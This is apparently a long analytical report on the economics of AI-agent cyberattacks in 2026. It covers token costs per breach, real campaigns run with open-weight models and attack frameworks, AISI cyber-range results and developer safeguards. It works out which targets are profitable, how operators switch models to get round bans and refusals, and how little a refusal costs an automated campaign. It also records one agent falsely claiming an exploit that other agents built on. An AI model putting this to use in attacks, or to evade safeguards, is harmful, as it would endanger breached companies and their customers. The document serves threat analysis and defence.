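| None | $50 | $10,000 | 200 |
| $500 | $550 | $10,500 | 19 |
| $5,000 | $5,050 | $15,000 | 3 |

Agents are cheaper in every row, but much of their advantage disappears when the other costs are high. When those costs are $5,000, tokens make up only 1% of the total, so even free tokens would hardly affect which targets were worth attacking. To bring the total down much further, agents would have to take over the selling and laundering as well.

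An operator can save some of this money by ignoring the less promising victims. The card thief in Gambit's investigation put card-stealing code on the websites of only about one in five of the breached companies. If the Cairn operator did the same, each shop that earned money would have to cover the tokens for five or six breaches, about $270. Adding $500 of work on that shop gives a break-even value of $770, compared with $2,970 if the operator had to do the work at every breached company.

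It is unknown whether the operator made any money. The published accounts report no ransom or card sale, and Reuters could not establish how much data left the victims' systems. Because the operator planned to profit later, NorForge had time to work with Reuters to notify victims and to try to get the panels taken offline. When a victim removes its backdoor, the operator loses access it has already paid for. If half of the breached sites removed their backdoors before the operator returned, the token cost per remaining site would double to about $100.

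### Hired testers and purchased access

A penetration test costs far more than $50. At $50 an hour, one tester's 40-hour week costs $2,000. Google's researchers assumed an annual salary of $500,000 when estimating the cost of human attacks, which comes to about $9,600 a week. But a company hires a tester to examine one system without damaging it, and expects a reliable list of weaknesses and advice on fixing them. The Cairn operator needed only one way into each site and could abandon any site that proved difficult.

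For the same reason, an attacker who spends $50 cannot count on breaking into a chosen company. The money pays for about twelve attempts at different shops, one of which succeeds. Twelve attempts at the same shop will all fail if it has no weakness the agents can find.

Rewards for reporting flaws are a closer match, since companies usually pay them only for results. The extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000, which are 40 and 100 times the estimated token cost of a Cairn breach. These payments reflect what a flaw is worth to the company that has to fix it, so they don't show what it cost to find.

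Criminals can also buy access to a network that somebody else has broken into. If a seller asks $1,000, that price covers the seller's failed attempts, labour, risk and profit, whereas the $50 covers only tokens. The access may also differ, since a buyer might get an employee's login to a large company's internal network, while many of the Cairn breaches may have given access only to a public website. Buyers can choose a victim by size or industry, and will pay more for one that can afford a large ransom.

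However, the Cairn operator could sell access to the breached companies. If half of 100 footholds sold for $200 each, the sales would bring in $10,000, twice the estimated token bill. The buyers would then steal cards or demand ransoms themselves. Selling access would suit an operator who is good at running agents but has no way to launder money.

### Why small shops become worth attacking

Criminals could already scan millions of small websites for one known flaw at a tiny cost per site, but they could not afford to spend a day studying each shop for its own weaknesses. An agent can do that for a few dollars. Cross reports NorForge's view that attacks this cheap make smaller online shops financially viable targets for the first time. "For the first time" is too strong, because mass scanning was already cheap enough to use against them.

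The traffic of the shops the operator chose gives a rough estimate of what one might be worth. The estimate assumes that the traffic figures are monthly visits, that 2% of visits end in an order, and that the thief's code collects every customer's card for a month. The smallest shops in the range, with 200,000 visits, would then yield 4,000 cards each, and the largest would yield 30,000. At ten cents a card, the price used in the earlier estimate for the card thief, a shop would bring in between $400 and $3,000.

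A skilled person who needs $10,000 per breach would lose money on all of these shops. If an attacker used agents and paid only for tokens, a shop would need 25,000 visits a month to be worth breaking into. Adding $500 of other costs per breach would raise that minimum to 275,000 visits, and most of the operator's range would still be profitable. Adding $5,000 instead would raise it to about 2.5 million, and none of the shops would be profitable. The result depends heavily on the price of a card. At $1 per card, the minimum with $5,000 of added costs would fall to about 250,000 visits.

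The upper limit of 1.5 million visits suggests that the operator avoided the largest shops, perhaps expecting better defences. A medium-sized shop can process thousands of customers' cards a month and have nobody watching its servers at night. When a person's time was the main cost of an attack, the modest takings gave such shops some protection, but cheap agents remove much of it.

Eleven out of twelve attempts, or about 92%, already failed. If an attempt costs $4 and a successful one brings in $400, defenders would have to block 1 − 4/400, or 99%, of attempts before the operator no longer made a profit over the token bill. The shops would therefore have to cut the agents' success rate from one in twelve to one in a hundred.

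A shop can also reduce what a successful thief earns by finding the card-stealing code sooner. If it found the code after a week instead of a month, the thief's $400 would shrink to about $100. That would still cover $50 of tokens, but the remaining $50 would pay for only one hour of the thief's time.

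## Campaigns built from free frameworks and open-weight models

The criminal who attacked more than 1,200 websites appears to have used Claude Code for part of the work, so Anthropic could have interrupted the campaign by closing the attacker's account. Other attackers in 2026 combined free frameworks with open-weight models, which their developers cannot take back once people have downloaded them.

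Free attack frameworks are widespread. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, counted about 4,200 exposed AI hacking tools worldwide (Abdullahi, 2026, *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances*). A separate investigation led by Japan found about 1,000 servers that attackers had probably used for AI-driven attacks since October. Most held tools such as Artex, an autonomous penetration testing system (The Straits Times, 2026, *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks*). Investigators had already linked Artex to intrusions at Japanese companies and to a campaign against South Korean financial institutions (Trend Micro, 2026, *ARTEXだけではない*). Neither count measures how many criminals use these tools, because authorised testers run the same software and one attacker can run many copies.

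### How one person attacks many organisations

A person who breaks into a network by hand is busy for nearly the whole attempt. An agent's attempt also takes time, but the operator only has to start it, make occasional decisions and deal with the results. If an attempt lasts *T* hours and takes *h* hours of the operator's attention, one person can keep about *T*/*h* attempts going at once. If a ten-hour attempt takes 15 minutes of attention, one person can run about 40 at a time, or 160 in a 40-hour week. Working by hand, at the 20 hours per attempt used in earlier examples, the same person could make two attempts a week.

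Successful attempts take more attention than failed ones. Let *s* be the hours needed to start and supervise an attempt, and *u* the hours needed to make use of a breach. With *p* as the chance of success, the average attention per target is

*h* = *s* + *pu*.

Suppose *s* is five minutes and *u* is ten hours, the time assumed earlier for turning a breached shop into money. If one attempt in twelve succeeds, the operator can handle about 44 targets a week and gets 3.6 usable breaches. If half succeed, the operator can handle only about eight targets a week and gets 3.9. Agents that are better at breaking in would save tokens but hardly increase what this operator can steal. To gain more, the operator would have to drop the less promising breaches or leave more of the later work to agents.

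### Twenty-five operations with Cairn

The fullest account of a campaign run on open-weight models is *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It describes Chinese-speaking attackers who used their own version of Cairn. Unit 42 tracks the activity as CL-STA-1238.

*Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, and gained unauthorised access or took data at ten of them. Unit 42 believes that one operator or a small team ran all the operations, with attempts against 19 organisations under way within two weeks. If each attempt took 20 hours by hand, 19 would take 380 hours, or nearly five people working full time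 for those two weeks.

The operator often typed little more than a target's internet domain and a one-line goal. The model then worked until it ran out of options, judged that it had reached the goal, or was stopped by the operator. The operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. A person would need a strong reason to spend 50 hours, more than a working week, on one doubtful target, whereas an operator using an agent pays mainly for the extra tokens.

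Seven of the targets belonged to the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four in human rights and civil society. At a semiconductor company, the attackers created new administrator accounts. A system connected to a defence-policy programme exposed about 500 user records, some with American military or government email addresses. At a US teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records. That figure comes from the attackers' own software, and they may not have copied the records they could open.

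At an industry standards body, the attackers obtained dozens of working logins and overwrote a document that members were voting on. Spies who wanted to stay hidden would have had little reason to change a document that members were likely to read. Unit 42 does not explain the change, but the agent may have made it while testing its access.

Unit 42 judged "with moderate confidence" that the campaign was intelligence gathering linked to China. The targeting of human rights groups supports this, since they seldom have much money to extort. The teachers' union is weaker evidence, because a criminal could also sell a million personal records.

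The attackers gained access to about half of their targets, a higher success rate than the one in twelve for the criminal who attacked online shops. But Unit 42 counted any unauthorised access or theft of data as a success, which could include small leaks, and the attackers tried some targets more than once. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) adds that the researchers could not link every operation to a target. If some of the unlinked operations were failed attacks on other organisations, the true rate was lower.

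An earlier case had a much lower success rate. In July, Unit 42 described a lone attacker who used DeepSeek's model in the Hermes framework and gave it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The agent found targets, looked for tools to exploit them and began attacks without further human action. The attacker tried more than 460 targets, but Unit 42 could confirm only three successes, IT Brew reports. Unit 42 attributed the confirmed damage to work the attacker did by hand.

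The operator in the later campaign did not leave everything to the agents either. One task, against a semiconductor equipment supplier, began with the addresses of the company's VPN gateways and shared passwords for several of its sites, which somebody had gathered beforehand. The time that took, or the price if the operator bought the information, is part of the attack's cost but isn't reflected in the length of the agent's run.

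Unit 42 concluded that autonomous AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. The agents got in through weak passwords, exposed cloud services, faulty login checks and old published software flaws. Unit 42's wider review later that month, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also found agents carrying out intrusions with standard tools. Patching and better passwords therefore still work against such attacks, but an organisation that has neglected them can no longer rely on attackers lacking the time to find it.

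### Saving the expensive model for hard targets

Thirteen of the 25 operations ran on GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Eight ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and four on the more capable and more expensive V4 Pro. None of these models refused the work. The attackers appear to have compared them, and switched to Pro when they returned to targets that had withstood attacks using Flash.

Suppose an attempt costs $2 with the cheap model and succeeds 30% of the time. Trying 100 targets once each then costs $200 and produces 30 breaches, at about $7 each. Suppose the expensive model costs $20 an attempt and breaches 20% of the remaining targets. Trying it on all 70 costs $1,400 and produces 14 more breaches, at $100 each.

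A criminal who would accept any company as a victim would do better to attack new targets than to retry the failed ones. The same $1,400 would pay for 700 attempts with the cheap model, and about 210 would succeed. Retrying makes sense for an attacker who wants a particular organisation, so the switch to Pro fits Unit 42's view that the campaign was espionage. A criminal would also retry an unusually rich victim.

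### How other operators divided the work

Whereas Cairn's agents all work from one shared board, other frameworks give each agent a fixed role, as a company does with its staff.

In one campaign, CyberStrikeAI, a free penetration testing tool, divided the work among 44 agents that covered reconnaissance, testing for flaws, exploitation, keeping access, copying data and writing reports. TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, found the campaign on an exposed server. The platform tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in a short period in October 2026, at least 16 of them in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026). TrendAI did not report how many organisations the platform broke into, who the operator was, or which models the agents used, so the models may not have been open-weight.

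The report on each organisation used the same format and included an index of the evidence. This lets the operator spend less time on each target after the agents have finished. If a uniform report takes ten minutes to read and raw output takes an hour, the operator would save about 16 hours over 19 targets.

The number of agents in a framework is a poor measure of how much a campaign can do. CyberStrikeAI's 44 agents were used against about as many organisations as the CL-STA-1238 operator attacked with Cairn. An agent with a narrow role may be idle for most of a campaign, while a framework with only one agent role can run many copies of that agent.

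SecFlow, another framework, turned its operator's short instructions into tasks for AI agents specialising in reconnaissance, exploitation, data collection and reporting. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, traces the campaign through five exposed servers to targets in six countries and nearly a dozen sectors. The deepest intrusion was into Beijing's Fengtai district government, where the operator took credentials, administrative documents and health records. The operator also got into a university's campus-card system. Hunt.io does not give a motive. The operator spoke Chinese, but a Chinese intelligence service would be unlikely to attack Chinese government offices.

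SecFlow's agents stored their findings in shared files, so several specialists could work on one target without repeating each other's steps. Mistakes also spread through these files. One agent wrongly reported that it had exploited a flaw, and others built on the claim. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, yet the framework kept assigning tasks based on the first report. Its written procedures required a reproducible result before an agent could accept a finding, but they evidently did not stop the error from spreading. A person who read the first few failed tests might have stopped the rest.

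The operator of BOSSAI, a system of 12 agents, deliberately avoided that kind of supervision. Some agents built and maintained the system while others scanned and attacked, with some overlap. *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used the agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and military systems. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, and the theft of medical data. It says the operator's aim is unclear but was presumably to make money, although it also calls the campaigns espionage.

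The operator had told the agents not to bother him or her. The agents then skipped some potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, as outside the task. They also made mistakes and produced more data than one person could handle. Even at only ten minutes of reading per target, 300 targets would take the operator 50 hours. Leaving the agents alone reduced the attention the operator needed to give during the attacks, but reviewing the data afterwards offset some of that saving.

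Criminals can run a large campaign even when they supervise the AI more closely. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes criminals who had a person approve the AI's work and still targeted an estimated 62 organisations. If the approvals took half an hour per organisation, the total would be 31 hours, less than one working week. A few minutes spent rejecting a false finding or redirecting an agent to a better victim could easily make up for that time.

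Other criminals are starting to supervise their AI less. According to ReversingLabs, Cisco Talos described UAT-10147, a financially motivated group, as going from AI-assisted scripting to "semiautonomous offensive orchestration". But in TrendAI's two other cases from Japan, attackers still ran large campaigns with AI in a minor role. In one, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to speed up planning and toolmaking. In the other, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October, using AI only to help write tools.

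TrendAI concluded that AI gives attackers more workers, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". This agrees with Unit 42's finding about complexity, and Hunt.io traced SecFlow's confirmed breaches to exposed services, unpatched applications and stolen credentials. However, TrendAI and Hunt.io both studied attackers who had left their own servers open, and more careful attackers may use agents for harder work.

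### What a ban or refusal does when models are interchangeable

SecFlow's operator could switch between Claude, Qwen (a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba) and DeepSeek without changing how the framework assigned tasks. Kathir (2026), in *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents*, points out that because the framework is separate from the model, an operator can change provider and keep working the same way. A new model could also read the files the previous model had left and continue from there.

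Attackers in these cases often used more than one model. The attacker in Unit 42's July case relied mainly on DeepSeek but had also set up four other Chinese models and tested Claude Code. Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes a separate campaign that combined those two tools against government and financial systems in four countries.

If one developer bans such an operator, the damage depends on how good the next-best model is. Let *c*₁ and *p*₁ be the cost and success rate of an attempt with the banned model, and *c*₂ and *p*₂ the same for its replacement. The ban raises the cost per successful breach by

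*c*₂/*p*₂ − *c*₁/*p*₁.

Suppose an attempt with the banned model costs $20 and succeeds one time in ten, while an attempt with the replacement costs $10 and succeeds one time in forty. The cost per breach doubles from $200 to $400, which is still only 4% of the $10,000 that the skilled person in the earlier example needed. The operator also needs four times as many attempts per breach. A ban helps most when a target is too hard for the replacement, because it then stops the attack altogether.

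An attacker who can switch between models needs only one capable model that will comply. If five models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, and do so independently, all five will refuse a given harmful request only 59% of the time. If they all refuse the same requests, the figure stays at 90% and switching models doesn't help the attacker.

Commercial models helped BOSSAI's operator build the system but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them. Chinese open-weight models also refused, and their responses included lectures about the law. Acronis found that this forced the operator to use models altered to remove their refusals, running on local hardware. These were less effective, and the hardware limited how much they could do. But the CL-STA-1238 attackers met no refusals from DeepSeek or GLM, so open-weight models do not refuse attackers consistently.

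An attacker may use an open-weight model through its developer's service rather than on private hardware. SecFlow's settings, for example, included direct connections to DeepSeek's and Alibaba's services. Those companies could have seen the requests and closed the accounts, just as Anthropic can with Claude. But a banned user of an open-weight model can still run the same model through another hosting company or on a private machine.

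Moving to a private machine can reduce the number of targets an operator can attack, even if the model is free. If the operator owns enough hardware to run four agents day and night, and each attempt takes ten hours, the machine can run about 67 attempts a week. An operator who spends 15 minutes on each attempt has time for 160 in a 40-hour week, but would have to rent or steal more computing power to run that many. More of the attempts would also fail with a weaker model.

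## What controlled tests show about ability and price

Records of real campaigns rarely show how much more often a weaker model fails than a stronger one. Attackers also choose different targets, so it is hard to tell whether an attack succeeded because the agent was capable or because the target was easy to breach. In a controlled test, experimenters can run several agents, or agents and people, against the same network and record every failure and the cost of every attempt.

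### Agents against paid professionals

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set ten security professionals and several AI agents to find flaws in the same live network, which had about 8,000 machines and belonged to a large university's computer science department. The professionals received $2,000 each and had the same access as a student. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, also entered their own agent framework, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model gives tasks to up to eight other agents at once, and a separate component checks their findings before submitting them.

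The researchers scored each valid finding on its severity and on how technically difficult it was to discover and exploit. A version of ARTEMIS that combined models from several companies came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. A cheaper version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 came seventh.

| | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
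| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | $59 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | $18 | $30 |
| Average professional | 7.1 | 6.9 | $60 | $87 |

The last column assumes ten hours of work, the period over which the researchers scored the agents. The professionals' $60 an hour is based on the average salary of an American penetration tester. At the $2,000 the participants actually received, each valid finding cost about $290.

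The study's summary compares $18 an hour for an agent with $60 for a professional, but the agent that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour. In 2025, a version of ARTEMIS could match a strong professional or cost much less per hour, but none did both. These prices leave out supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents the whole time, ready to stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Paying one person $50 an hour to watch the cheaper agent would raise its price to $68 an hour. A criminal who doesn't care about damaging the network can avoid that expense.

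The agents raised more false alarms than the professionals. Two of the professionals' 71 submissions were invalid, compared with two of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS and five of 11 from the cheaper one. In one case ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with software that needs a mouse and a screen, so it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that every professional had given up on because modern browsers refused to open its login page.

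Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that it had more difficulty recognising a promising weakness than exploiting one.

The scoring favoured difficult work, which a criminal has no reason to prefer. One professional submitted 13 valid findings with the highest total severity, but came fourth because most of them were technically simple. Conditions were easier than in a real attack because the IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for a penetration test, which usually lasts one or two weeks, and ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

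GPT-5's performance depended heavily on the framework it ran in. It outscored five professionals in ARTEMIS, two in OpenAI's Codex and none in CyAgent, a simpler research framework. On a standard set of hacking puzzles, the framework made little difference: GPT-5 solved 49% in ARTEMIS and 46% in CyAgent. A framework that plans and keeps notes seems to matter more on a large, untidy network than on a short puzzle.

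These results are for models from 2025. In 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* reported that a leading frontier model had carried out every stage of an attack on a real network by itself. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of the 18 models the company ranked, scoring 13 to Claude Mythos's 80, but rivalled Mythos once the company connected it to a specialised attack framework. Booz Allen is a government contractor and uses the findings to argue that the United States should speed up its work on AI attack and defence. Still, the effect of the framework agrees with the ARTEMIS results.

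AISI also tested agents on a real system of its own. One frontier model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens. The whole project, which included other methods of testing, cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

### Counting steps through a simulated network

AISI mostly uses simulated company networks, because a live network changes from week to week and a test on it is hard to repeat with next year's models. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires the 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and has to collect credentials, move from machine to machine and finally copy data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

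An agent's score is the number of steps it completes before it runs out of tokens, usually at a limit of 100 million. AISI normally averages the score over ten runs. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten runs. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven incomplete runs averaged fewer than 18.

Completion rates can rise quickly once a model gets that far. If every step had the same chance *r* of success and one failure ended the attack, the chance of completing all 32 steps would be *r*<sup>32</sup>. A model that succeeded at 93% of steps would finish about one run in ten, and one that succeeded at 98.4% would finish about six in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty and agents can retry them, but small gains in reliability at each step still compound over a long attack.

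AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs on The Last Ones and three of ten on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before. By the summer the best American models were reaching step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average.

The same attack was harder for open-weight models. UK AISI and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one run in ten. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the attacks.

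AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run using all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. If an $85 attempt worked six times in ten, each complete attack would cost about $142 on average. If it worked one time in ten, each would cost $850, still less than the $1,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at $50 an hour.

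DeepSeek V4-Pro is about 70 times cheaper per run than Opus, but it did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was never among the best at hacking. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated attempts help only if the failures are partly bad luck. If the model cannot do step 12, every attempt will end before it. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. A better framework could help them keep track of the plan.

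### What a larger token budget buys

AISI found that on shorter tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, every doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. With a limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

Extra spending therefore eventually raises the cost per success, *c*/*p*. If each doubling of the spending on an attempt adds *b* to the chance of success, a doubling lowers *c*/*p* only when *b* is greater than *p*, because *p* must more than double. Suppose a $10 attempt succeeds 10% of the time and each doubling adds ten percentage points. The cost per success is $100 at either $10 or $20 an attempt, $133 at $40 and $200 at $80.

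An attacker may still want the larger budget if the target is valuable. Doubling the spending costs another *c* and earns another *bV* on average, so it pays when *bV* is greater than *c*. In the example, going from $40 to $80 pays if the target is worth more than $400. Tests with small budgets may therefore reflect the danger to small shops fairly well but understate the danger to a bank.

Tests with small token budgets also miss some abilities completely. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its shorter tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. Larger budgets also make progress appear faster. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. This length doubled every 67 to 91 days with 2.5 million tokens per task, but every 40 to 50 days with 50 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security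 Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

### A network with no planted weakness

The designers of The Last Ones deliberately planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The network belongs to a fictional research company and has separate corporate, management and research sections. An agent starts without credentials for any of them and has to gain administrative control of the research section.

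Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so the newer model cut the price of the same attack by about 60%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

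Because none of the 12 runs failed, $168 is also roughly the cost per successful breach, about three times the $50 estimated for the online shops. The model might still fail sometimes. With a true success rate of 78%, it would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, and the cost per successful breach would be about $215.

Zorz reports that the agents formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. In most of the criminal campaigns of 2026, agents got in through weak passwords, published flaws and exposed services. The test suggests that the best models can now do more than those cases required, at a price many criminals could afford. However, AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the public versions might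 not do the same work.

### How the tests differ from real attacks

Several features of the tests make success easier than it would be against a well-run company. The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. The agent also starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody to investigate alerts or remove the intruder. Zorz also notes that AISI had to turn off a Windows security feature for technical reasons, and that a mistake in the router's settings let agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike those of most real companies.

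The lack of defenders in these tests matters because the models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. The security company Irregular tested the two skills on separate sets of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its score on evasion was 52%, up from 51%. An agent that is easy to detect may therefore succeed in every test without defenders and still fail against a company whose staff monitor its network.

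Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI later saw the same model defeat a hardened network in every completed run. Different meanings of "hardened" may explain much of the disagreement. Zero Energy followed many good security practices, but the missing defenders, the disabled feature and the router mistake all helped the attacker. Neither result is enough to show whether a well-defended network is safe.

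In other respects, the tests probably understate what attackers can do. AISI has generally used a simple agent framework, and Booz Allen's results suggest that a specialised one can greatly improve a weak model's performance. A person could also guide the agent past the point where it stalls, and real attackers give their agents unrestricted internet access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened its controls on such access after agents in an earlier test used it to act against real people and systems. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after that change.

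An attacker can choose an easier target than the test network. GLM-5.2 usually stalls about a third of the way through The Last Ones, but an attacker who finds a database exposed to the internet may not need the other 21 steps. The Chinese-speaking operator used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 models with Cairn to help compromise ten of at least 19 real organisations. The tests are therefore better evidence of how models compare than of how often an attack on a real company will succeed.

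### The defender's bill

Companies can use the same models to look for their own flaws, but the search is a small part of their cost. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a seven-hour scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan used Claude Sonnet 4.6, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Contrast estimates that sorting the real flaws from the false alarms would cost about $128,000, assuming that an engineer who costs $72 an hour spends half an hour on each finding. That comes to 1,780 hours, or most of a working year.

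Contrast has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The article recommends monitoring software while it runs, which is the company's speciality, and Contrast Security's *Contrast Code* describes one of its products that uses AI to sort findings. The $128,000 is the estimated cost of reading every finding, but a sensible team would start with the most serious. Reading only the 1,000 that the scan rated high-severity would cost $36,000, which is still more than 100 times the price of the scan.

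Spending more on the scan reduced the work of sorting its results, but not necessarily the total cost. Contrast estimated that a more careful system, with a specialised agent for each type of flaw, would use $43,000 to $107,000 in tokens on the same application. Including the labour of sorting the results, the total would be $65,000 to $150,000.

Repeating a scan did not show which findings were real, either. On a smaller application, only 6 of about 35 different findings appeared in all three runs of the simple scanner. Contrast Security also had a panel of three models vote on 523 findings. The panel confirmed 15%, but engineers found that half of those were false.

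AISI had similar trouble when it tested its own system. It expected source code analysis to be easy, but this took more human time than any other method because only the most experienced engineers could pick out the reports that mattered. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* also found the results noisy, and estimated that continuous scanning could cost $500,000 a year in tokens for each employee who used it. Tenable also sells security software, so it may benefit from such findings, but AISI doesn't sell a scanner.

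An attacker has less sorting to do than the company, because the attacker can stop at the first usable flaw, while the company has more than 3,500 findings to read. If half of the panel's confirmed findings were false, its results imply that about one finding in 13 is real. An attacker who checked findings at random, at half an hour each, would then reach the first real flaw after 13 on average, at a cost of about $470 at the engineer's rate. That flaw might not provide a way in. Most attackers also cannot read a company's private code, though anyone can read the code of the free software it uses.

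## How developers' safeguards slow attackers

A criminal who uses a frontier model through its developer's service normally faces the safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests. These safeguards raise *c*, the cost of an attempt, by taking up the criminal's time, closing accounts or leaving the criminal with a weaker model.

### Checks before the first request

An attacker first needs an account, and because of regional restrictions, a criminal in mainland China usually has to get one through a middleman. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers also registered accounts automatically and exploited free trials. Sign-up checks therefore delay such attackers somewhat and leave them with less reliable accounts, but cost them little money.

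Proof of identity could cost an attacker much more. Anthropic asks individual security professionals who want to do riskier work for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, according to its help page *Cyber Verification Program*. Suppose having a name on file raises the chance of arrest from one in ten to one in five, and an arrest would cost the attacker $20,000. The expected loss then rises by $2,000, enough to pay for 40 breaches at the Cairn operator's estimated token cost. But the check identifies only the account's owner, so it doesn't deter an attacker using a stolen account.

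### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to decline harmful requests. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 for verified security users gave the example of a request for code to exploit React2Shell, the flaw that the Bissa operator exploited more than 900 times. The ordinary version either flagged the chat or declined and offered to help detect the flaw, while the version for verified users built a demonstration.

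A refusal slows an automated campaign most when a person has to deal with it. Five minutes of the operator's time, at $50 an hour, costs about $4, as much as the Cairn operator's estimated token bill for a whole attempt. Dealing with one refusal at each of the 1,200 websites would take 100 hours and cost $5,000, doubling the campaign's bill. Dealing with only one refusal in the whole campaign would add about $4.

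The model has to decide whether to help largely from what the user tells it, and it usually can't check whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. Google found that attackers often pretended to be security experts. The beginner in Addis Ababa said he had permission, and his agents seldom refused.

Developers therefore add classifiers, automated filters that flag or block harmful requests independently of the model. Guru and colleagues describe filters on Anthropic's most capable models that block requests for things like ransomware or mass data theft. OpenAI uses both safety training and classifiers that look for suspicious activity. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists classifiers for Gemini alongside protections within the model.

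Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced hacking work, such as combining several exploits. A version for vetted defenders, which lacks the filters around the model, responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for a smaller group, responded to 95%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, presumably because Sol was trained to refuse them. The filters may matter more for requests that the model would accept.

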